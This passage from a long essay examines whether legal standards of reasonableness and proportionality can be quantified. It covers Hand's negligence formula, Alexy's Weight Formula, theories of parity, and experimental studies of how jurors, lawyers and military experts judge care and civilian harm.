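Nobody in 1944 could have known P to within 10 percent. Telling a rate of 6 in 10,000 from one of 5.4 in 10,000 with reasonable confidence would take records of roughly 670,000 days on which a barge lay at a pier with nobody aboard. A thousand barges would produce that many in two years, but most of those days would not resemble a January afternoon in a wartime harbour. There would be too few similar days to estimate P this precisely, and including the rest would give a P for different conditions.

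It is also uncertain how much the bargee could have helped. Hand described P as the probability that the barge would break away, but a bargee on the *Anna C* could not have prevented that. The bargee could only have noticed the leak and called for help. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), defines P more carefully, as the increase in the probability of harm when nobody takes the precaution.

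Better data would not settle whether to count the barge as well as the flour, because that is a legal question. The barge belonged to the company whose care was in dispute. Jaeger notes that scholars disagree about whether L includes a careless person's own losses and whether B includes the burden a precaution places on other people.

When a storm is coming, the owner would still be careless if P and L were both half as large and B twice as large. The formula is therefore most reliable in cases that hardly anyone would find difficult. Hand came to a similar view in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), calling attempts to calculate negligence in this way "illusory" because the factors seldom allow a "quantitative estimate". A judge can still use P, L and B as a checklist of what to consider, which is roughly how Hand had used them in 1947.

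### Do courts use it anyway?

The formula owes its fame largely to Richard Posner, who began writing about it in the 1970s as a law professor at the University of Chicago and later became a federal judge. Posner argued that Hand had only made explicit what courts had long meant by negligence. If people must pay for accidents they could have prevented for less than the expected loss, they will take the precautions that are worth their cost and no others. On this view, courts were already encouraging the efficient amount of safety before Hand wrote down the formula.

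Posner was not troubled by the lack of figures in real cases. In a 1987 opinion, *McCarty v. Pheasant Run*, he explained that juries have to make rough judgments because lawyers rarely give them the numbers. Sometimes the numbers do exist, as in a 1988 case that Jaeger describes. A company had lost money to forged cheques and argued that its bank should have inspected every cheque instead of a small random sample. Inspecting them all would have cost the bank about $125,000 more a year and would have stopped few if any additional forgeries. The company said that the cost was irrelevant, but the court disagreed and the bank won. The case clearly illustrates Hand's balancing, but it was an easy one because PL was close to zero.

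In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, Wright (2003) disputes Posner's history of the formula. Hand was a federal judge from 1909 to 1961 but mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949. According to Wright, Hand did not use it to decide negligence in any of them, and "essentially abandoned" it in the last. No other judge on Hand's court mentioned it.

Other courts showed little more interest. Wright counted 150 decisions that cited *Carroll Towing* between 1947 and July 2002, fewer than three a year, although almost every American law student reads the case. One came from the US Supreme Court, 57 from federal appeals courts, 43 from other federal courts and 49 from state courts. Of the 57 appeals court decisions, 25 came from Posner's court after he joined it, and Posner or his like-minded colleague Frank Easterbrook wrote almost all of those. Judges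 almost never mention the formula when they instruct juries.

Stephen Gilles, a legal scholar who has defended the formula, reads the record differently. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) quotes him as writing that judicial opinions in a majority of states recognise this kind of balancing as authoritative. Both scholars could be right, because a court can approve of a test and then decide the case on other grounds. In 2010 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law carry weight with judges, listed the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the "primary factors" in reasonable care, but did not adopt the inequality itself.

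Citation counts show that judges rarely used the formula openly, but they are weaker evidence against Posner's claim that judges used it without saying so. Jaeger cites a historical study that provides more direct evidence on that claim. Gary Schwartz read nineteenth-century accident cases from New Hampshire and California and found none in which the expense of a precaution was enough to excuse a defendant for omitting it. If those courts had been weighing B against PL, they should have excused some defendants who omitted expensive precautions against small risks.

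### Who imposes the risk on whom

Wright also thinks the formula is unjust because it adds up everyone's expected gains and losses without regard to who benefits and who bears the risk. Most people think this matters. They object when someone exposes strangers to substantial danger for private profit, even if the profit is larger than the expected harm. They don't think a bystander must take on a serious burden to rescue a stranger, even if the benefit to the stranger would be greater than the burden. They consider a rescuer heroic rather than foolish, even if the risk to the rescuer was greater than the chance of success.

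Suppose that, in the harbour example, P falls to 4 in 10,000, so that PL is $16 a day, while a bargee still costs $20 a day. Suppose also that the whole loss would fall on the owner of the flour. Under the formula, the barge owner may leave the barge unattended. This saves the barge owner $20 a day and leaves the flour owner $16 a day worse off on average. The flour owner has not agreed to this and will get no compensation if the flour sinks.

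Wright prefers a test based on Immanuel Kant's idea that people are free and equal and that nobody may treat another person as a mere means. On the strictest version of this view, it is unreasonable to impose a significant risk on people who have not accepted it, however great the burden of avoiding it. Jaeger finds this view in *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case from 1951. A cricket ball had flown a hundred yards, over a fence, and hit a woman in the road. One of the judges, Lord Reid, thought the court should consider how likely and how serious such an injury was, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. In his view, a club that could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. The club won because the chance of hitting anyone was so small.

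This approach drops B but still needs a number for how large a risk must be to count as significant, and Jaeger reports that no scholar in the Kantian camp has tried to supply one. A developer persuaded by Wright would have to replace the threshold B/L with a fixed limit on risk, and set that limit without guidance from the theory.

Some writers take a position between the two, on which people must take a precaution unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk. Safety regulators use a similar test of "gross disproportion". In the formula, this means multiplying PL by some number k greater than 1. If k is 2, so that risks to other people count double, the $16 becomes $32, which is enough to require a bargee. But the right k probably depends on the relationship between the parties. The flour owner chose to send flour by barge and pays less for transport if barges are cheap to run, while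 the woman in the road got nothing from the cricket. A single k would treat the two cases alike, and a list of ks for different relationships would be open to the same objections as any detailed rule.

Gilles's work suggests a better reply to Wright. Gilles proposed that when a court asks jurors what a reasonable person would have done, it leads them to imagine someone who bears both the costs and the benefits of care. Such a person would treat a stranger's loss exactly as they would treat their own. This answers the complaint that the formula licenses selfishness, since a barge owner who cared only about their own money would ignore the flour. It also explains why the formula doesn't distinguish between the people involved, because impartiality seems to require that.

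This does not fully answer Wright, though. Someone who owned both the barge and the flour would save $20 at an expected cost of $16, and so be $4 better off on average. When two people own them, one gets the savings and the other gets the risk. The reply is more convincing if the roles keep changing. If every firm in the harbour sometimes leaves a barge unattended and sometimes has cargo at risk from other firms' barges, they all gain in the long run. This is roughly true of drivers with one another. It is less true of drivers and pedestrians, and hardly true of a company that tests self-driving cars in a neighbourhood where nobody can afford one.

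A defender of the formula could also adjust the numbers for fairness, for instance by making L larger when the victim gains nothing from the activity. That would protect the formula from almost any counterexample, but the person choosing L would then be judging what is reasonable, and the multiplication would add nothing to that judgement.

### What people count as reasonable

In American negligence cases, jurors usually decide what is reasonable, with little guidance. Gilles recognised that the dispute about what negligence means in practice therefore depends partly on what jurors actually do when a judge tells them only to think about a reasonable person. Psychologists and lawyers have since tested this.

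Jurors might judge reasonable care by whether a precaution was worth its cost or by what other people would have done. Jaeger's 2021 experiments compared these two standards. In the first experiment, 99 Americans each decided four invented cases. In one case, a man suffered burns that a transport company could have prevented by buying chemical trucks with reinforced sides. The reinforced trucks would have cost either $25,000 or $75,000 extra and prevented $50,000 of expected harm. Participants also learned that either 10 or 90 percent of companies in the same position would have bought them.

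Participants were much more likely to find the defendant negligent when most others would have taken the precaution (77 percent of the time) than when few would have (49 percent). Whether the precaution was worth its cost made no significant difference. In a second experiment with 111 people, the economic contrast was much larger, with the precaution costing either nine times the expected harm or a ninth of it, and there was still no effect. But custom did not fully explain participants' judgments. In the first experiment, 42 percent found the defendant negligent even when few others would have taken the precaution and it was not worth its cost.

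Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, in *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025), point out that the jury instruction in these experiments defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", which may have nudged people towards thinking about custom. But real instructions often use the same words, so real jurors get the same nudge. Training also seems to matter. When Jaeger tried the materials on a small class of doctoral students in law and economics, nearly all applied the economic test.

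Jaeger's newer study left out the information about custom. Across five experiments, 1,046 people read about a case and rated from 1 to 8 how far they agreed that the defendant had acted unreasonably. In the first experiment, a farmer chose a cheap method of farming that might cause a landslide and destroy a neighbour's barn. A safe method would have cost either $6 or $100,000 more. The chance of a landslide was either 0.2 percent or 20 percent, and the barn was worth either $4,000 or $400,000.

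PL runs from $8 to $80,000, so the safe method is always worth using at $6 and never at $100,000. If people used only the formula, their judgments would depend on which of the two prices Dylan faced, and not on the chance of a landslide or the value of the barn. People did judge Dylan more harshly when the safe method cost $6, but they also did so when a landslide was more likely, whatever the safe method cost. The value of the barn had no significant effect, even though the formula gives it the same weight as the probability. In the formula, a 20 percent chance of losing a $4,000 barn and a 0.2 percent chance of losing a $400,000 barn both come to $800.

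Probability affected people's judgments more than the value of the barn did. The formula would not predict this even if people rated conduct as worse the further PL exceeds B, because the two should then matter equally. Bad arithmetic does not seem to be the explanation either, since the additional effect of probability remained in the fifth experiment, where Jaeger told participants whether a cost-benefit analysis favoured the precaution. The effect also appeared in cases of personal injury and in a case against a company, though in the company's case there was less sign that people cared about cost.

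The two studies are consistent if people do care about cost but care more about custom when they know what it is, a possibility Jaeger mentions. Jaeger also describes a 2022 study by Choshen-Hillel, Guttel and Harel, whose participants were more willing to excuse a farmer whose spray endangered a neighbour's trees if the farmer was trying to prevent a $5,000 loss than if the farmer was trying to gain $5,000, a distinction the formula does not make.

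### Between the average and the ideal

Other researchers ask people for amounts instead of verdicts. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, ran three experiments with 48, 59 and 217 people recruited online. In the third, some participants estimated the average number of weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial, others the ideal number, and others the reasonable number. The mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the legally reasonable. Participants put the reasonable time for returning a product at five weeks, between an average of four and an ideal of six.

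Tobia asked people to imagine that they were jurors. The amount they considered reasonable fell between the average and the ideal for 18 of 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day, and for 11 of 13 quantities closer to legal disputes, such as the interest rate on a loan. Tobia concludes that "reasonable" is a hybrid concept, partly about what people do and partly about what they should do.

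Tobia and colleagues then took 33 of these questions to 2,351 people in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States. In nine of the ten countries, the median reasonable amount was between the average and the ideal, or equal to one of them, for at least 85 percent of the questions. India was the exception, at 30 percent, about what chance would produce. The amounts varied between countries. For example, Italians thought 20 loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood were reasonable, while Americans thought 10 were. But both figures were between the country's average and ideal, which were 30 and 12 in Italy and 12 and 6 in the United States.

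The count is somewhat generous because it includes ties. For example, Americans gave 24 hours as the average, the ideal and the reasonable notice for a landlord to give before entering a flat, which counts as a success for the theory. Without ties, the share of questions that fit the pattern stays above half in eight countries, but falls to just under half in Lithuania and to zero in India. The researchers recruited people in different ways, including word of mouth and extra credit for students, so they warn against reading anything into the differences between countries.

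A developer could try to replace Hand's formula with a system that estimates what people do and what they think best, then picks a point in between, but that point varies with the kind of quantity being judged. In Tobia's statistical model of the answers from imaginary jurors, the average and the ideal had about equal weight for everyday quantities, but for legal ones the ideal had nearly twice as much weight, at 0.65 against 0.36. As Tobia and colleagues acknowledge, the model also doesn't show how far someone can depart from the reasonable amount before their conduct becomes unreasonable. If 10 weeks is a reasonable wait for a trial, a court still has to decide whether 12 weeks is unreasonable.

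### What reasonableness ought to mean

These experiments are good evidence against the psychological claim that ordinary people apply Hand's formula without knowing it. People don't apply it exactly even when given all the figures. The evidence is limited because participants read short invented cases, mostly on their own screens, and did not sit through a trial or deliberate with other jurors. Still, anyone who wants to predict how a jury will judge a self-driving car would do well to find out what other drivers do and how likely the accident was, as well as whether PL was larger than B.

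Whether the law or a developer should follow these judgments is a separate question. Tobia argues that the law should treat reasonableness as a hybrid, partly because courts have traditionally used the word that way and partly because many legal theories hold that a legal term should keep its ordinary meaning. The second argument depends on the premise that ordinary meaning should govern, and a survey of ordinary meaning cannot establish that. Tobia and colleagues take no position on that premise.

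This approach has some merit because people can more easily obey a standard that matches what they already think. Waldron's worry about the driver and the magistrate is also smaller if both start from the same ordinary concept. Legal experts seem to share much of that concept. Tobia and colleagues report a survey of more than 600 American law professors in which 84 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that what is customary should inform judgments of reasonableness, 70 percent said the same of what is good or fair, and only 40 percent said the same of what is efficient.

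But ordinary judgments can depend on factors that few people would defend on reflection. Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment in which people assessed therapists who had treated a possibly dangerous patient. Of the participants told that the patient later became violent, 24 percent found the therapist negligent, compared with 6 percent of those told that no violence followed. A therapist has to act without knowing how things will turn out, so it is hard to see how the outcome could change what care was reasonable at the time. A developer who trained a system on such verdicts would be teaching it to judge care partly by its outcome.

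Custom can be a poor guide too. In 1932, fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, Hand wrote in *The T. J. Hooper* that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end say what care requires. Relying on custom is a particular problem for widely used software. If a company sets its cars' speed partly by the average driver's speed, and then sells enough cars, the average will increasingly reflect the company's own earlier choice.

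## Can proportionality be calculated?

Hand's formula compares a burden with a risk, and both could in principle have a dollar value. The last step of a proportionality test looks harder to quantify, because a court may have to weigh public health against the freedom to run a business, or an insult against an order to pay damages. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy nevertheless wrote a formula for it in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003).

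Alexy compares balancing with subsumption, which means applying a rule to a case. Under German law, killing treacherously is murder, which carries life imprisonment. Killing a sleeping person who has taken no special precautions is treacherous, so a defendant who did that gets a life sentence. This conclusion follows logically once the court has accepted the premises, but logic does not supply the premises. Alexy wanted to show that balancing has a similar structure, with arithmetic in place of logic. The formula specifies which judgments a court has to make and defend, and how they combine.

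### Light, moderate and serious

The basic idea is Alexy's Law of Balancing, under which the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. A court first grades the harm to the right as light, moderate or serious. It then grades the importance of satisfying the competing principle by asking how badly that principle would suffer without the measure. Both grades therefore describe an interference, one actual and one hypothetical, so the court can compare them on the same scale.

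Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did roughly this when tobacco companies objected to printing health warnings on their products. The court considered the duty a minor interference with the freedom to pursue a profession, whereas a total ban on tobacco would have been a serious one. The reasons for the warnings were weighty because the health risks of smoking are grave. The court called the outcome "obvious".

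In another case, the satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with freedom of expression, because it might discourage the magazine from similar work. It then considered the insults separately. The magazine had given several people joke birth names, including "born Citizen" for the federal president, Richard von Weizsäcker. In that context, "born Murderer" was at most a moderate interference with the officer's right to protection of his personality, which was not enough to justify a serious interference with free speech. The court considered it humiliating to call a severely disabled man a "cripple", and therefore a serious interference with his right, so it saw no flaw in the decision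 to award damages for that insult.

Alexy codes the three grades as 1, 2 and 4 and divides the intensity of the interference by the importance of the competing principle. A result above 1 means that the interference is disproportionate:

| Interference with the right | Competing principle: light (1) | Competing principle: moderate (2) | Competing principle: serious (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
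| Moderate (2) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Serious (4) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The tobacco warnings come to 1/4, and the damages come to 2 for "born Murderer" and 1 for "cripple". A value of 1 is a tie, so balancing gives no result and Alexy leaves the choice to discretion. This matters most when a court reviews a statute, because the legislature is then free to decide.

Alexy doesn't think anyone can measure these intensities on a continuous scale. The numbers only illustrate the structure of the reasoning, and even three grades are sometimes too many. A court could divide each grade into three, making nine, since people understand phrases such as "a very serious interference". Dividing them again would produce labels like "seriously slightly moderate". A court has to justify its classification, and it can't justify one that nobody understands. By that test, few developers could justify a loss weight of 0.37.

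### Adding abstract weight and reliability

The complete Weight Formula has two more factors on each side:

C = (I_1 × A_1 × R_1) / (I_2 × A_2 × R_2)

Here C is the weight of the restricted right in the particular case, and I stands for the two intensities. A is a principle's abstract weight, meaning its importance regardless of the circumstances. Life has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes, but many constitutional principles have equal abstract weights, which then cancel out. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Alexy codes it as 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false.

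Suppose a curfew would certainly interfere with freedom of action, to a moderate degree, and it is only plausible that it would avert a serious danger to life. If the two principles had equal abstract weight, freedom of action would score 2 and life would score 4 × 1/2, which is a tie. If life has an abstract weight of 4 and freedom of action 2, the ratio of freedom's score to life's is 4/8, or 1/2, and the curfew is justified.

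A court seldom states all six values, but a reader can sometimes use the formula to infer a missing one. In its judgment on cannabis, the Constitutional Court upheld a criminal ban although it was uncertain whether the ban was necessary to protect public health. It found the legislature's assumptions "maintainable", which Alexy codes as 1/2. The interference with liberty was certain. Since public health can score at most 4, its side of the formula is at most 4 × 1/2 = 2. The ban could therefore be constitutional only if it interfered with liberty no more than moderately. A judgment may never state that premise, but a critic can now identify and dispute it. Readers can similarly infer from a threshold how heavily one kind of error is weighted against another.

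### When the coding decides the case

Alexy's inference about cannabis depends on coding "serious" as 4. If the code is 3, public health scores 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is less than liberty's 2, and a moderate interference is enough to make the ban unconstitutional. If the code is 5, public health scores 2.5 and outweighs liberty. The judgments about the case are the same under all three codes: serious is worse than moderate, moderate is worse than light, and the evidence is plausible but not certain.

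The simple formula does not have this problem. It only compares two grades to see which is higher, so any numbers that increase from light to serious give the same verdicts. An ordinal scale is therefore enough, provided both principles are graded on the same one. The complete formula multiplies, so its results depend on how many times worse a serious interference is than a moderate one, which a ranking does not show.

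Leaving abstract weights aside, each side can have nine combinations of intensity and reliability, which makes 81 possible cases. In 63 of them, the rankings alone determine the verdict because one side ranks at least as high as the other on both factors. In the other 18, one interference is more serious but less certain than the other, so the verdict depends on the numbers assigned to the ranks. Ten of those 18 are ties if "serious" is coded as 4, but only four are ties if it is coded as 3. Because ties leave the decision to the legislature, the choice of numbers affects how much discretion it has.

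When the interference with a right is certain and the abstract weights are equal, the calculation becomes Hand's comparison, with reliability in place of probability. If "moderate" is coded as 2 and "serious" as 4, a moderate restriction aimed at a serious danger is permissible when the reliability is at least 2/4, or 0.5. The threshold becomes 0.67 if "serious" is coded as 3 and 0.4 if it is coded as 5, so anyone who picks a number for "serious" also picks a threshold for evidence. The analogy with Hand is not exact, because "plausible" does not mean a probability of one half, and the number assigned to "plausible" therefore needs its own justification.

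Alexy prefers codes that double because he thinks that rights gain force disproportionately as interference with them gets worse. On the nine-grade scale, the worst mismatch is something like life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street. The prisoner's freedom then has a weight of 256 with doubling codes, but only 8 with codes from 1 to 9 and subtraction instead of division. His view is plausible, but it assumes a cardinal scale.

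The choice of codes can reverse the result. A very serious interference has a reliability of 1/4 if its factual basis is only "not evidently false". With doubling codes, it scores 256/4 = 64 and outweighs any factually certain interference that is at most moderate. With codes from 1 to 9, it scores 9/4 = 2.25 and no longer outweighs a factually certain interference at the top of the light range.

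Scholars disagree about whether Alexy's scale is ordinal or cardinal. In *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, Ríos Carrillo (2024) criticises Matthias Klatt for calling it ordinal and argues that it is cardinal but imprecise, just as we can see that one cloud is much bigger than another without being able to measure either. The ordinal description fits Alexy's simple formula, while the imprecise cardinal one fits his complete formula.

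A judge who treats the numbers as illustrations can set the arithmetic aside when a tie depends on the numbers chosen, and argue about whether the evidence is good enough for so grave a restriction. A developer who puts 1, 2 and 4 into a program can't do this, because the program will act on the calculated result.

### Is the weighing arbitrary?

Some critics object to balancing even when it doesn't involve numbers. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Alexy quotes, thought there were no rational standards for weighing, so judges do it "either arbitrarily or unreflectively, according to customary standards and hierarchies". The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink similarly thought that balancing ultimately depended on subjective decisions.

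Alexy replies that the German judges gave reasons for their grades. They explained why damages might silence a magazine and why "cripple" is a humiliating word. They followed precedents, but this would have been mere custom only if they had not cared whether the precedents were correct. They also argued for their conclusions in public, so they were hardly unreflective.

This is a good answer to the charge of thoughtlessness, but the result could still be arbitrary, because another judge could reflect just as carefully and choose a different grade. Alexy admits that people can dispute whether "born Murderer" was only a moderate insult. If it was serious, the case is a tie and the damages for it could have stood. Researchers have run experiments to test whether thoughtful experts actually reach different verdicts.

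### A common point of view

Another objection is that the two sides are incommensurable. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". An insult in a magazine and an order to pay 12,000 marks do seem to have no common unit.

Alexy agrees that one cannot compare the two sides directly, but says that a court compares how important each is from the point of view of the constitution. Judges may disagree about what the constitution requires, but they are still answering the same question. This common point of view and a scale, even a crude one, are enough to make the two sides commensurable. Anyone who denies this would have to say that people cannot argue rationally about what a constitution requires.

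Grégoire Webber, one of the critics Ríos Carrillo discusses, finds this unhelpful because judges rarely name the common standard they use, and "constitutional importance" may just be a label for whatever they think matters. Ríos Carrillo answers that a standard can exist even if people disagree about its content or have no name for it. That seems right, but agreeing on what to compare doesn't guarantee a common unit for comparing it. Two people can both ask which job is better overall without knowing how many extra days of holiday would make up for a less kind boss.

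Francisco Urbina makes the stronger objection that more of one constitutional value does not amount to more of another, just as a house does not become pretty by being very big. If one law is better for privacy and another is better for safety, there may be no further property, such as being "optimal", that one law has more of.

Ríos Carrillo replies with lopsided cases. Hardly anyone doubts that a large gain to public health justifies a small burden on cigarette makers, although trade and health are very different values. If a difference in kind made comparison impossible, it would be impossible here too. Urbina responds that such examples rest on intuition, and that an intuition about large and small amounts does not explain how anyone could put the values on one scale. But a court can uphold the cigarette warnings without that explanation, and needs it when the interests on both sides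 are serious and neither clearly outweighs the other.

### Neither better nor worse, nor equal

Someone who can't say whether nine needless visits are worse than one missed child probably couldn't decide about ten visits either. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) gives a similar example about careers. Suppose a particular legal career seems neither better nor worse than a particular career in philosophy. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the raise would have made the legal one better. So neither was better, and they were not equal either. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974.

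Chang uses tastes to answer the objection that one career really is better and people just can't tell which. Someone who has a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would beat the first tea but not the coffee. It is hard to believe that one drink tastes better to this person in a way they could never discover. Sceptics can accept this about tastes and still object that people have no special authority about careers or constitutional rights. Chang answers that people often conclude after careful study that neither option is better. A hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written may conclude that neither has shown more talent, rather than that it is unsure who has.

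Many philosophers infer that the options cannot be compared at all. Chang thinks they can, and that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She starts with a very bad sculptor who was clearly less creative than Mozart, then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in a single respect, ending with Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one such small step could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart. If no step does, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even if neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

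This resembles the puzzle about reasonable speeds, where no single extra tenth of a mile per hour seems to matter. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the resemblance defeats Chang's argument, because the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Ríos Carrillo reports that the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott takes hard proportionality cases themselves to be vague. Endicott's example is a British rule that refused marriage visas unless both partners were at least 21, in order to deter forced marriages. The rule would clearly be proportionate if it prevented many forced marriages and delayed few willing couples, and clearly disproportionate if it prevented few and delayed many. In between, it may be neither true nor false that the benefit is greater than the harm.

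The small-improvement argument is more secure than the claim about parity because it shows only that such options are not exactly equal, provided one trusts the judgments in the examples. That is already a problem for a system that gives each option one number, since either one number is higher or the two are the same. A developer might instead give each option a range and count one as better only if its whole range is higher. Suppose the legal career gets 40 to 60 and the philosophical one 45 to 65. If a raise moves the legal career to 41 to 61, the two careers' ranges still overlap, so neither counts as better, which is the right result. But the legal career's new range also overlaps its old one, so the career with the raise does not count as better than the same career without it. *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that ranges of this kind cannot represent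 parity.

On Alexy's coarse scale, a small improvement need not break a tie. If the Düsseldorf court had awarded 11,900 marks instead of 12,000, the award would still have been a serious interference with free speech, and the case would still have been a tie. A tie on this scale therefore does not mean that the two sides are exactly equal. Virgílio Afonso da Silva accordingly treats these ties as cases of parity, which he takes as a reason to defer to the legislature.

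Ríos Carrillo thinks parity can also occur when the grades differ, because they reflect only how much a measure interferes with a right, not in what way. A tiny inheritance tax might interfere only lightly with property and still seem insulting to some people. The formula would then give one side more weight even though neither outweighs the other. A defender of Alexy could reply that a court should give the tax a higher grade if it finds the tax insulting, but the court would then be using the grade to express a conclusion it had reached by other means.

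Ríos Carrillo argues that whether two options are equal or on a par affects how a judge should choose between them, even though the judge may choose either one. If they were exactly equal, the judge could toss a coin without regret, but if they are on a par, the judge has to commit to one and stand behind it, or follow some lesser consideration, such as which ruling fits better with existing law. Litigants would object to a coin toss, but they might also object if the case were merely vague, so their objection is weak evidence that parity exists.

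### Magnitudes without numbers

In *The Logic of Proportionality*, Giovanni Sartor holds that proportionality judgments are quantitative even when they contain no numbers, a position between Alexy's arithmetic and the view that balancing has nothing to do with quantity. Załuski's *Remarks on Giovanni Sartor's Paper, The Logic of Proportionality* describes this as reasoning with magnitudes to which nobody assigns numerals. People do something similar when they see that one crowd is larger than another without counting. Sartor's *A Quantitative Approach to Proportionality* (2018) draws on psychological research about this ability to handle approximate magnitudes, and argues that such reasoning is still subject to arithmetic and can be made to fit precedent.

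For instance, suppose a court has upheld large health warnings on cigarettes, and a new law requires smaller warnings on an equally dangerous product. Suppose also that the benefit is no smaller. Because the burden is lighter, a court that struck down the new law would have to identify some other difference between the cases or admit that it had changed its mind. It could do either without deciding how much health is worth in terms of commercial freedom. But if the new warnings are larger and the product is more dangerous, the court can't decide the case from the precedent without some idea of how much the warning size and the danger have each increased.

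Sartor's account explains how people can reason well about proportionality without a cardinal scale, at least in cases like the smaller warnings. A developer could use it to test a system, though not to set a loss weight. A system that accepts one measure but rejects another with more benefit and less harm has made a mistake, whatever the right exchange rate between benefit and harm is.

### Lawyers judge a targeted killing

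*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports an experiment on how experts apply the proportionality standard. In the summer of 2013, 331 Israeli legal experts, half graduate law students and half working lawyers and academics, each read one of sixteen versions of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. The versions combined four descriptions of the plan's aim with four of the danger to people's rights. Participants answered four yes-or-no questions, on the plan's goal, suitability, necessity and balance of benefit against harm, and rated its overall proportionality from 1 to 6.

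Approval varied with the facts in the direction the law would suggest. It was 20 percentage points more likely when the aim was to prevent an attack rather than punish one, and about 24 points more likely when the target's car was outside an urban area, with fewer bystanders at risk. But describing the attack to be prevented as severe made no detectable difference. On Alexy's formula, severity should count heavily, as the value of the barn should have in Jaeger's landslide case. The wording may have been too weak or the sample too small to show an effect.

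Political views made a larger difference than any single fact. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that self-described hawks on the Arab-Israeli conflict would find a plan proportionate 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent for people in the centre and 52.1 percent for doves. But there was no sign that hawks and doves reacted differently to the facts. Both became more willing to approve a plan when fewer bystanders were in danger. They seem to have agreed on whether each fact counted for or against a plan, but not on how much justification was enough.

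*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* treats political preference as legally irrelevant. That is fair if it means a lawyer should not favour a plan because of which party supports it. But to apply the proportionality test, a lawyer must judge whether a military benefit justifies a danger to bystanders, and a person's view on that is part of what makes them a hawk or a dove. It is unclear what else a lawyer could use, since the doctrine sets no weights for the benefit and the danger.

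Alexy hopes that structure will make balancing more rational, but the experiment gives this only limited support. Fewer plans passed when the researchers required a yes to all four questions than when they considered the balancing question alone. The longer test did not make judgments more sensitive to the facts or less closely tied to politics. But every participant answered all the questions, so the study did not compare people who used the full test with people who had never seen it. It also covered one bitterly contested policy in one country, and no lives depended on the participants' answers.

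### How many civilian deaths are too many?

The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The rule took its present form in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which contains no figure for "excessive". In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked whether experts could at least roughly agree on what the rule requires.

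Researchers gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers and 960 members of the American public, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. The experts and officers responded to the relevant features of the scenarios but did not converge on similar answers. According to *Study Reveals*, an article from the Israel Democracy Institute, where the researchers carried out the study, Americans and non-Americans differed considerably, both among academics and among officers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. These questionnaire answers don't show how either army behaves in war.

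Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the missing element was a coefficient that could be multiplied by the military value of an attack to give the permitted number of civilian deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he told the institute. The calculation would also need a unit for military value.

In both studies, people took account of the right facts but did not agree on the verdict. This is roughly what one would expect if experts can rank cases along each dimension, as Sartor's account suggests, but have no common scale for trading one dimension against another.

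### Does disagreement call for a fixed number?

If proportionality depends on who is judging, whether an attack goes ahead, and whether the civilians nearby survive it, may depend on which officer is on duty. Proportionality does not seem to meet Waldron's condition for a good standard, which is that those who act on it and those who judge them will probably reach the same answers. A fixed numeric limit would treat like cases alike, and commanders would know beforehand what they could be punished for.

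Whether a number would be an improvement depends partly on why the experts disagree. Suppose ten experts accept the same exchange rate but apply it erratically, so that their answers about how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in one attack scatter around five. Averaging the answers would cancel much of the error, and a limit based on the average would be more reliable than most individual judgments. Now suppose five experts say none and five say ten, because they disagree about what a soldier may do to civilians to win. The average is again five, but none of the experts thinks it is right. It is a compromise between two moral views, and a survey can't show that either side ought to accept it.

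The evidence points at least partly to the second kind of disagreement. Error alone would not make hawks approve so much more often than doves, or make American officers accept more deaths than Israeli officers do. A fixed number would make the experts' decisions consistent without settling their disagreement, because it would impose one side's exchange rate, or a mixture, on everybody.

People accept an arbitrary number as a speed limit because traffic is safer when drivers go at similar speeds, and someone who would have preferred 60 loses little by driving at 55. A uniform limit on civilian deaths has less benefit, and targets differ far more than roads do. A limit of five deaths might be much too high for an attack on a fuel truck and too low for one on a missile about to hit a city. Varying the limit with the target would again require the missing coefficient for weighing civilian deaths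 against military advantage.

A low ceiling is easier to defend than a complete formula. People who disagree about whether three or ten deaths would be excessive may all agree that a hundred would be, and a ceiling could rule that out whatever the officer on duty thinks. But if the rules forbid more than ten deaths, a commander may infer that nine are acceptable, even for a target that does not justify any. Holton's maxim about exceptions helps to explain this inference.

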